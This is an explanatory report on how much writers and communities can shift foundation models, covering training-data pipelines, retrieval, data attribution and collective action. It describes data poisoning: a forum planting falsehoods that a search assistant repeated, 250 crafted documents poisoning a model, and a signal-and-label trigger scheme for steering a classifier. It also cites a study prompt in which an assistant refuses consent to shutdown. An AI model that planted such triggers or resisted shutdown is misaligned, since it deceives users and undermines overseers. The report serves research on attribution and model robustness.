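# How much individuals and communities can shift what a foundation model learns

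## How outside text reaches a model, and what counts as shifting it

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The best known are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their knowledge, and some of their style and judgement, comes from text that many millions of people wrote for other reasons, such as encyclopedia articles, forum arguments, recipes, court rulings and fan fiction. Hardly any of those people had a say in how a developer used their words. A single writer, a club of volunteers, a government and a boycott can all affect the data to some degree, but it is far from obvious that any of them can change a model's knowledge, output or preferences.

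How much a piece of text influences a model depends heavily on how it reaches the model, because developers discard most of what they collect and weight the rest very unequally.

### From a web page to a model

The companies that make the leading commercial models describe this route only in outline. OpenAI (2025), for example, lists data collection, initial filtering, removal of duplicates, pretraining and post-training. Open projects publish figures, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, gives counts for nearly every step.

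Suppose a gardening society puts an essay on its website arguing that gardeners should stop using peat. First a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, has to find it. The Olmo team took most of its text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using 104 of its periodic dumps up to the end of 2024. The society can ask crawlers to stay away by posting a small file called robots.txt on its site. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, accepts these opt-outs, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

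Some developers also apply opt-outs to old crawls. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, an open Swiss model. Its developers used robots.txt files from January 2025 to identify blocked sites, then removed those sites from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the rest. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word.) Site owners can therefore withdraw old pages as well as new ones, but only from developers who choose to apply opt-outs retroactively.

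The developer then applies its own rules. The Olmo team dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and anything its language detector did not label as English. If the society wrote its essay in Welsh, this last rule would remove it. The team then removed duplicates in three passes.

| Olmo 3 web data | Documents |
|---|---|
| As collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
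| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in pretraining | 3.15 billion |

These figures don't give the chance that a page was kept, because the dumps contain many copies of the same pages and much of what was removed duplicates pages that stayed. The last two rows come closer, showing that the team used about one in three of the distinct pages that got through cleaning.

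The middle rows matter most for anyone hoping to organise. If a thousand members paste the same essay onto their own sites, the developer keeps only the most recently crawled copy. If they paste only a long paragraph into otherwise different pages, the last pass cuts most of the repeats, since it looks for any passage of 500 bytes (about 80 words) that recurs. A thousand essays that the members wrote in their own words would probably all get through, even if they all argued the same point, because these methods detect only repeated wording.

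The Olmo team then weighted the surviving pages by topic and quality, sorting them into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 bands of quality. A small classifier scored the quality. The team trained it on examples of good text, mostly chatbot conversations and instructions, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and used ordinary web pages as the bad examples. An essay that carefully answers a question presumably scores better than a rant with the same message.

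The score then determines how often the page appears, a practice called upsampling. In the report's example, the team discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times, the maximum it allows. For *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, the developers also remove duplicates before upsampling, so that any repetition is deliberate. They treat the number of years a document has stayed online as one sign of quality, which favours old, stable pages over a burst of new ones.

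Developers also weight topics. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to estimate which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. The mixture they ended up with had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does, which left less room for other subjects. Nobody in this process checks whether the essay is right about peat. Developers come closest to judging content when they block unwanted sites and, for Apertus, drop the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages.

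The model is first pretrained, in the largest stage of training, to predict the next token across the whole mixture, which for Olmo 3 came to 5.93 trillion tokens. The next stage, midtraining, is much shorter and uses selected documents. Olmo 3's midtraining set held 100 billion tokens, so any page in it makes up about sixty times as large a share of midtraining as it would of pretraining. Few pages are included, because the team drew the web text for this stage from the top tenth by quality and used only about one in fifty of those documents.

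A community's text can also reach a model through synthetic data based on it. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The team did not upsample them, and used 2.5 billion of the 3.7 billion tokens it had. For midtraining, however, it had a language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and these made up 3% of the mixture. Multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from Reddit threads made up 5.9%. This multiplies a community's influence, but while a question can carry a fact from a thread, it is hard to see how much of the tone or argument it could carry.

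A text's timing in training may add to its effect. *Olmo 3* cites earlier research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The Apertus team ran pretraining in five stages and added its dedicated Wikipedia dataset only in the last one.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and the developer's choices matter most at this stage. OpenAI describes it as refining the base model with feedback from people, including academics and experts. The Apertus team used about four million example conversations and then rewarded preferred answers, chosen partly by reference to a written charter of values. The peat essay isn't used directly in post-training. Post-training is also a source of values itself, so it could hide or reverse any leaning the essay left in the model.

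### Learning and looking things up

A web page can also change an assistant's answer without changing the trained model. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they look up web pages while answering and compose the reply from what they find.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which puts a short AI-written answer above search results, displayed a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *Incident 1644* in the AI Incident Database records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The rabies story is linked to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope of fooling AI systems. The forum was only months old but had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

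AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the false story that Donald Trump died of rabies. The model did repeat the story, but it got it from a web search, not from training. DuckDuckGo's help pages explain that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and generates a brief answer from it. In *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google's AI Overviews*, Weinberg adds that the company keeps the sources to a minimum, usually two. One false article was therefore about half of the cited material behind that answer, a far larger share than a forum could hope to have of a training corpus. DuckDuckGo, which said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, fixed the result without retraining a model. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* confirms that the tool no longer presents the story as true.

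People often mistake retrieval for training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes inventing a hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots more likely retrieved the story, because 24 hours is much too short for a new training run.

A false page that reaches a model through retrieval may also enter training data if a later crawl collects it. But a change in the model's answers through retrieval isn't evidence of a change in what it has learned. The retrieval effect lasts as long as the page stays up and the search tool keeps returning it.

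### Four things that might change

"Influence" can mean changes of very different sizes. The peat essay could affect a trained model in four ways, listed here in what is probably order of increasing difficulty.

The model might recall a fact from the essay, such as that peat builds up at about a millimetre a year. A simple test is to ask it questions whose answers are in the essay and hardly anywhere else, and count the correct replies. A stricter test asks for the exact words. The Apertus team planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating them between 1 and 128 times, and then checked whether the model could reproduce them. Even after 128 exposures it largely could not, because the team had used a training method that leaves out about 2% of the tokens to prevent recitation. Performance on ordinary tasks held up. A model's failure to recite a page is therefore weak evidence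 that the page had no effect.

The model might also come to link a topic with a theme, without any opinion being involved. For example, when asked for a few lines about compost, it mentions bogs and carbon where it used to mention tomatoes. Researchers can generate several hundred short texts on the topic, from prompts that never mention the theme, and count how often the theme appears. With access to the model's internal probabilities, they can also measure directly how likely "climate" has become as a continuation of a sentence about peat.

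A change of stance is a change in the position a model's answers favour on a contested question, such as whether shops should stop selling peat compost, as distinct from a change in its knowledge of the subject. The tester has to word the question in many ways, some leaning each way, because a model may agree with whatever the question presupposes. The replies are then sorted into for, against and non-committal. A second language model can do the sorting. The Apertus team used one to score answers to controversial prompts against the team's charter, though for training rather than testing. The second model may also be biased, so people need to check a sample of its verdicts.

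The largest change would be in the model's general disposition. It would give more weight to environmental harm when someone asks about holidays, pensions or what to cook, even if the question has nothing to do with peat. To detect this, a tester needs to ask a broad set of questions on subjects the new text never touched and find a shift in the same direction across many of the answers. This takes a lot of work, and testers can easily mistake a change of tone for a change of values.

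Outside text should shift a fact more easily than a stance, and a stance more easily than a general disposition, mainly because of how much other text competes with it. Few other pages may state the fact, while thousands contain arguments about peat, on both sides. Nearly everything in the corpus bears on a general disposition. Post-training also works directly on stance and disposition. Experiments could overturn this expectation.

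Any such measurement needs a comparison with a model that did not get the text, and the difference between the two is the text's counterfactual effect. Developers routinely make such comparisons for whole datasets. In one small trial, the Olmo team continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, half of them questions from Reddit threads, and compared it with a model that got only web pages. The Reddit version scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (58.8 against 55.6), and lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (21.2 against 22.4). So forum posts did change what a model could do, for better and worse, although only after a machine had rewritten them and at a share of the training text that no forum would reach in practice. The trial doesn't show whether the posts shifted any opinions, since the team prioritized tests of science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics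 and code.

### How small is a small share?

A group's *share* is the fraction of the training data it supplies. Its *count* is the number of its documents in that data. If a developer doubles the training data and the group writes nothing new, the share halves and the count stays the same.

Apertus, at 15 trillion tokens, is a convenient reference point for corpus size. That figure is still realistic, since *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for a more recent open model. Suppose a very productive writer has published five million words, the equivalent of fifty long books, and every word enters the corpus once.

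5 million words ÷ 0.75 ≈ 6.7 million tokens

6.7 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.00000044, or 0.000044%

That is one token in about 2.2 million. English Wikipedia has around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words, by the count of Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*. The same sum gives 6.7 billion tokens, or 0.044% of the corpus: one token in about 2,200. A thousand times the writer's share, and still less than a twentieth of one percent for the work of millions of editors over 25 years. (At 17 trillion tokens it would be 0.039%.)

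Nobody outside the leading laboratories can do this calculation for their models. In the European Union, all providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the template asks for size only in three broad bands. OpenAI ticked the top band, "More than 10 trillion tokens", for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 are also in this band, as is an open model with just three billion parameters. OpenAI has disclosed even less in California, where its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers only to "trillions of tokens".

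A writer also cannot find out whether a particular site is in the data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of the European summaries, found no provider that named the specific websites it crawls. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that training data "continues to be opaque".

There is a serious argument that most people's shares of the training data are too small to shift what a model learns. The newsletter Data Leverage is broadly in favour of collective action over data, but its *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) concedes that the marginal effect of any one person or small group shrinks as training sets grow. One contributor among ten can make a visible difference to a model's accuracy, but one among ten million cannot, at least on general abilities.

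But the raw share is the wrong number for several purposes, partly because it ignores how heavily a text is weighted in training. Under a scheme like Olmo 3's example, the writer's best pages would count seven times. If all five million words reached a midtraining set of 100 billion tokens, they would make up one token in 15,000. That assumption is generous for an individual, but something similar does happen with Wikipedia. In the last stage of Apertus's pretraining, Wikipedia text in all languages came to 33 billion of the roughly 3 trillion tokens available, or about 1.1%.

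Machine-written text makes an author's influence even harder to estimate. The company that prepared the data for Trinity Large generated over 8 trillion tokens of such text, which shrinks every human author's share of the total. But when the generating model works from people's pages, as with Olmo 3's quiz questions, some authors also gain influence that isn't captured by counting their own words.

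The choice of denominator matters even more. When someone asks a model about peat bogs, the corpus's text on football is mostly irrelevant. If the corpus held twenty million words on some narrow subject and our writer had produced five million of them, that would be a quarter of the relevant text, whatever the size of the corpus. Data Leverage similarly argues that as developers push general models into more fields, more people become one of the few specialists in a subject. Writing a large share of the text on a subject mostly helps a person shift the model's facts and associations. It helps much less with general disposition, where the competing text is nearly the entire corpus and the person's share of the whole is a better guide.

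For some effects, the number of documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) reports experiments in which 250 crafted documents were enough to compromise a model's output.

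## Estimating the effect of a single document

Counting words and documents gives only a rough idea of a writer's effect on a model. Measuring a document's counterfactual effect means retraining the model without it, which is too expensive to do for each of several billion documents. Researchers instead estimate the effect, a practice called data attribution.

Most attribution methods derive from the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects a result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning. The method uses calculus to work out how the finished model would change if one document had slightly more weight in training.

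### Deriving the influence function

A model is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For any document z, the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n documents as small as possible:

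R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

We call the best setting θ\*. If we add a little extra weight ε to one document z, training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the best setting moves slightly, to θ\* + Δ. The aim is to find Δ.

At the bottom of a valley the ground is flat, so at the new best setting all the slopes are zero:

∇R(θ\* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ\* + Δ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter, showing how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. Because Δ is tiny, a straight-line approximation works well for the first term:

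∇R(θ\* + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ\*) + HΔ

Here H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how each slope of R changes as each parameter moves. The term ∇R(θ\*) is zero, because θ\* was the bottom of the old valley. In the second term, moving from θ\* to θ\* + Δ makes a difference too, but it is a tiny change multiplied by the tiny ε, so we can ignore it. That leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ\*) ≈ 0, or

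Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Few people care about the parameters for their own sake, so the last step is to choose an output f(θ), such as the log-probability that the model answers "no" when someone asks whether to buy peat compost. Multiplying the shift in the parameters by the gradient of f gives the change in the output. Per unit of extra weight, this is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

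The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each document starts with a weight of 1/n. Removing it means setting ε = −1/n, so the estimated effect is −1/n times the influence.

The formula is easier to understand from right to left. The gradient of the document's loss gives the direction in which the essay pulls the parameters, and the pull is weak if the model already predicts the essay well. The inverse Hessian accounts for how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place, so the essay moves them less where many other documents constrain them. The gradient of the output then determines whether that movement changes the answer about compost.

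We can check the formula by hand on the mean of n numbers. Let the model be a single number θ, with a loss of ½(θ − xᵢ)² for each data point xᵢ. The best θ is the mean, m. At that point the gradient of the loss for xᵢ is m − xᵢ and the Hessian is 1. The output is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The influence is therefore xᵢ − m, and removing xᵢ should change the mean by

−(xᵢ − m)/n

or 1/n of its distance from the mean. The exact answer has n − 1 in place of n. If ten numbers average 50 and one of them is 90, the formula predicts that removing it lowers the mean by 4, and the true fall is 4.44. With a million numbers the gap would be negligible.

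Koh and Liang ran the same kind of check on simple image classifiers. They trained a classifier on 55,000 handwritten digits, picked an image it got wrong, and found the 500 training images with the most influence on that mistake. They removed these images one at a time, retraining the classifier each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was still 0.86.

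The influence of a training example depends heavily on how much other data counteracts it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon return to hospital, and arranged the data to include only four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many other children. For one of these mistakes, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, although together they made up 0.02% of the data, because hardly any other patients gave the model evidence about what to expect of a child. The same logic would explain why a writer's share of the text on a subject can matter more than their share of the whole corpus.

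### What large models force researchers to approximate

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. The derivation also assumes that training reaches a single best setting of the parameters, but a large network has many settings that are about equally good, and developers stop before training converges.

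Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that in these conditions the formula instead approximates what would happen if someone slightly adjusted the finished model to fit the document better, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. This describes models close to the finished one more than the training that produced it, so an essay that changed the course of training early on could have a low score.

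Methods differ mainly in what they give up to make the calculation feasible. Koh and Liang needed only the product of the inverse Hessian and a single vector, which they computed through many quick steps without writing out the Hessian. This can take thousands of steps for each output of interest, which is too slow for large models.

Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC, which is easy to invert. EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as independent and breaks each layer's part of the matrix into two much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. To save computation, they left out the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and searched only a sample of the training text, typically 10 million passages or more.

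Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) presented a method called TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They used it to search all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) on which they had trained a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar compresses the gradient of each passage to about 65,000 numbers, gives less weight to components that are large for almost any passage or question, and scales the result to a standard length. A passage scores highly if its compressed gradient points in the same direction as that of the question and answer. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, but the team could reuse them for any number of questions. Scaling stops long, odd passages from dominating the results, but it also removes information about how strongly each passage affects the model. TrackStar scores can therefore rank documents but can't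 measure how much each one changed the model.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead differentiates through the whole training run. Training is a long chain of small updates, each calculated from a batch of documents, and a document's weight enters the calculation of each update whose batch includes that document. MAGIC works backwards from the final output through every update, adding up the contributions of each weight. This gives the exact derivative for that run without approximating a Hessian or assuming that training reached the best setting. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the random starting point and the order of the documents fixed, because otherwise two runs on the same data would differ by chance.

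The researchers tested MAGIC by fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters on example instructions, then retraining it with random sets of 1% of the examples removed. MAGIC's predictions of the new losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, while predictions from EK-FAC and another established method were no better than guessing. However, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as the original training for each output examined. A follow-up, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), presents a method intended to cover many outputs at once.

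Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, had earlier found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, unfinished training and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters may not change its behaviour. MAGIC's success suggests that approximation errors caused much of the poor performance. But its tests measured loss, so they don't resolve the last problem, because a model can become slightly worse at predicting a sentence and still give the same advice. The evidence from pretraining at scale also comes from the approximate methods, so its broad patterns are more trustworthy than any single score.

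### How influence is distributed

Influence is concentrated in a small share of passages, but not in the work of any one writer. Grosse and colleagues found that, in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. They searched millions of passages, so that 1% still amounts to tens of thousands of texts.

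No single passage had a large effect. On their scale, an influence of 1 means adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In their largest model, scores above 0.1 (an increase of about a tenth) were rare, and none was above 1 in the eight cases they plotted. An increase of a tenth also matters less than it might seem, because it applies to one exact wording, which is usually very unlikely to begin with. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together.

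The kind of text that most influences a model's answer changes with the size of the model. In one test, the answer was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the answer, such as a news report on Israeli coalition politics containing the words "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer behind, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. When the question was a sum about hair clips, the small model's top passages included a legal dispute over clips on a lift, while the large model's included worked arithmetic.

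In larger models, text in one language also has more influence on answers in another. The researchers took the English passages that most influenced two answers, then translated the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated versions in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size.

So in a large model, the peat essay might affect answers that share none of its wording, perhaps even in other languages. But the same is true of everyone else's writing, so each answer also has more competing influences. It isn't clear whether a larger model gives an individual writer more influence overall.

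Surprisingly, a passage had much influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. If this holds for newer models, a page stating that "the main threat to bogs is peat extraction" would influence a model's answer to a question about threats to bogs more than its answer to one about what peat extraction threatens.

### Influential texts often don't state the answer

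Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, to test whether a model's answer to a factual question depends mostly on pages that state the fact. They used several search methods to find ten training passages for each fact, and had another model check whether any of the ten stated it. They also gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

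| Search method | Facts stated in at least one of ten passages | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a search by similarity of meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that contained the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. For the question of where the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, TrackStar's top passage was a catalogue entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the question of which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, it was the biography of a different Alemayehu.

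Some of these passages are still relevant. A model trained on little text about a person can guess a country from the person's name, or give the most common answer for that type of question. Text about other people with similar names strengthens such guesses. Even for facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the training data, only about 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names involved.

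Timing is another reason. The researchers suggest that a model learns very common facts early, so by the end of training the pages that state them produce smaller gradients and get lower scores. The pages from which a model first learned that Munich is in Germany could therefore appear to have had no effect.

The test also favors TrackStar, because the effect of one extra training step depends mainly on how well the gradients of the passage and the answer align, which is close to what TrackStar measures. The result is good evidence about which passages would change the finished model if it were trained on them now, but weaker evidence about which passages taught it the answer.

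Ruis and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap. They used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. But Chang and colleagues found that the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be narrower in today's much larger models.

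### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Because these methods take so much computation, developers often test data on small models, as the Olmo team did when choosing its mixture of topics. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well this works. They trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and checked whether datasets that were good or bad for a small model were also good or bad for a large one.

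Results from models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those from models with 760 million, although the larger models used 175 times as much computation. On some tests this held even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses. The match was weakest on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, particularly for the smallest models.

This is encouraging for comparisons between whole sources, such as Wikipedia and another collection of text. It is less helpful for a single essay, because two models might both improve when trained on Wikipedia while relying on different articles. The "large" model in this study was also smaller than the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues examined, so the study can't show whether small models would miss the shift from shared phrases to shared themes. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models could stand in for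 large ones when attributing predictions to individual examples, but they tested this on image classifiers.

### Testing the scores

Most studies of attribution have no independent record of which documents taught the model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created one in *Under the Influence*. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the sentences containing it from the training data, and trained one model on the full data and another on what remained. They then kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong. The removed sentences clearly mattered for these questions, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

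For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten training sentences that the methods scored highest contained the right pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a plain keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best result was 35% for a model trained on a general collection of open text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds of the top sentences for facts named only one of the two things the fact connected. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", so a system that paid writers according to these scores would sometimes pay for such fragments. The researchers think they scored well because scaling gradients to a standard magnitude favours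 very short texts.

For facts with reasonable support in Wikipedia, retraining without the sentences that connected the two names, and without many mentions of the rarer names, reduced accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could make the model more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because a competing answer had lost support. These were small models, each trained only once, so chance may explain some of the changes. Still, a community that withdraws its pages about a fact can't assume that the model will lose it.

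A high score doesn't guarantee that removal will have much effect either. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models learned to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then tried deleting them, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions and rewriting the answers. Deleting and doubling had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting consistently moved the models in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but didn't reliably predict the effect of changing the examples' weights. People who can edit influential text may have an advantage over people who can only withhold it. But the experiment concerned fine-tuning, where the developer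 controls the examples, and pretraining could work differently.

Deletion can work when the relevant examples are plentiful and distinctive. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless and half deliberately bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models' answers substantially less malicious. The method worked best when the researchers scored examples against a direction inside the model that represents the trait, rather than against a single sample answer, because scores based on one answer tend to favour texts with similar wording. Scoring against a trait is also closer to what a campaign would need, since a campaign would care about a stance, which no single sentence captures.

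A whole document can also be the wrong unit, because most of a high-scoring document may have nothing to do with its score. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 21%. Targeting about 2% of the tokens instead reduced toxicity at least fourfold, with little loss of fluency.

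Different methods also disagree about which documents matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Some methods used gradients, while others compared the model's internal states, the meaning of the texts or just their words. Rankings agreed moderately among methods of the same kind and poorly between different kinds. This doesn't show that all the methods are wrong, since keyword overlap was never meant to measure cause and effect. But a writer could rank near the top by one method and far down by another, so a claim about influence is hard to interpret unless it names the method.

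### Why a group's influence isn't the sum of its members'

Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital. Because the influence function is a linear approximation, it seems to allow estimating a community's influence by adding up the scores of its documents. But the method assumes that the model changes very little, which may not hold for a whole group.

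Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, pointed out that removing a group can move the parameters so far that the straight-line estimate becomes inaccurate. Their remedy was to include the next term in the approximation. Suppose each document has a weight of 1 and removing it sets the weight to 0. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the output changes with the weight of document i, and hᵢⱼ the rate at which gᵢ changes with the weight of document j. For a group of documents,

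effect of removal ≈ −(sum of all gᵢ) + ½ × (sum of all hᵢⱼ)

Adding up individual scores leaves out how documents affect one another's influence. These interactions can't be ignored for large groups, because k documents have k individual terms but k² interaction terms. For simple linear models, Basu and colleagues found that including them brought the estimates closer to the true effects.

Documents interact, so the effect of removing several together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects. If ten pages all state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so all ten have scores near zero, even though removing all ten may erase the fact. If instead the model needs two pages to reach an answer, one giving a writer's pen name and the other giving the writer's birthplace, removing either page loses the answer, so adding the two effects would count the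 same loss twice.

The mean of n numbers shows how large the error can be. If we remove k of the numbers, the true change in the mean is n/(n − k) times the sum of the individual estimates. When k is 1% of n, the sum is almost exactly right. When k is half of n, the true change is twice the sum, and when k is 90%, it is ten times as large.

Ilyas and Engstrom saw a similar pattern in real models. Their predictions were nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the data and less accurate when they removed 20%. But they removed examples at random, and a community's documents aren't a random sample. The gardening society may have written far less than 1% of the corpus but half of its text about peat-free compost. On that subject, the error is likely to resemble the error from removing half the numbers. Adding up scores is therefore least reliable for groups that supply much of the text on a narrow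 subject, which are also the groups that should have the most influence.

### What a community could learn from a score

A high score for a single document is a reason to look more closely, because it suggests that the model's answer is sensitive to that text or to something in it, perhaps a name or a turn of phrase rather than the argument. A low score is harder to interpret. The document may have had no effect, the model may have learned something from it early in training, or other pages may make the same point. Even an accurate score measures only past influence. As Matlin and colleagues argue, data that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, so the most influential old essay isn't necessarily a good guide to what the society should write next.

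Scores from pretraining also don't cover the later training that turns a base model into the assistant people use. Grosse and colleagues analysed base models, so their results concern how an answer became available to the model, not why the finished assistant prefers it to another.

A more convincing way to test a community's effect would be to remove all its documents at once, retrain the model, and compare the answers, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for facts and grammar. This is affordable with small models, and several runs with different random starts would show how much of the difference is due to chance. A community could try this with an open model whose training data is published. For a commercial model, only the developer has the documents and parameters that either approach requires.

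## How large a coordinated group must be

Attribution methods deal with text a model has already learned from, but a group planning a campaign needs to know in advance how much of the data its members must supply. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out an answer for a simple kind of model in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model trained on it.

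Their model is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. Suppose a freelancing platform trains one to tag résumés with skills. Some of the freelancers agree to insert an unusual dash (the signal) every 20 words and to label their résumés "web developer" (the target label). They hope the classifier will learn to give that label to any later résumé containing the dash.

### The bound and two worked cases

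Let α be the group's share of the training data. To measure success, S(α), researchers take ordinary résumés, add the signal, and count how often the trained classifier gives them the target label. Hardt and colleagues proved that success can't fall below a certain level. They corrected one term in 2024, and Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, give the bound in this form:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε)

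- (1 − α)/α is the amount of ordinary data for each item from the group. For a 1% group it is 99.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- Δ measures how strongly that ordinary data favours a different label. It is the largest gap, for any input containing the signal, between the share with the most common label and the share with the target label. It ranges from 0, when the target label is already the most common, to 1.
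- ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfect learner and must be below 0.5.

The proof is short when ε is 0. Take one particular input x that contains the signal. Let q(x) be the share of the group's data that looks exactly like x, and p(x) the share of ordinary data that does. The group adds αq(x) to the target label's total, while ordinary data puts a rival label ahead by at most (1 − α)p(x)Δ. The group can therefore lose only on inputs where

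q(x) ≤ [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × p(x)

We sum both sides over all the losing inputs. If the group's members are a random sample of the population, test résumés with the signal added look just like the group's own, so the left side becomes the group's failure rate. On the right, the p(x) terms add up to at most ξ. The failure rate is therefore at most [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ.

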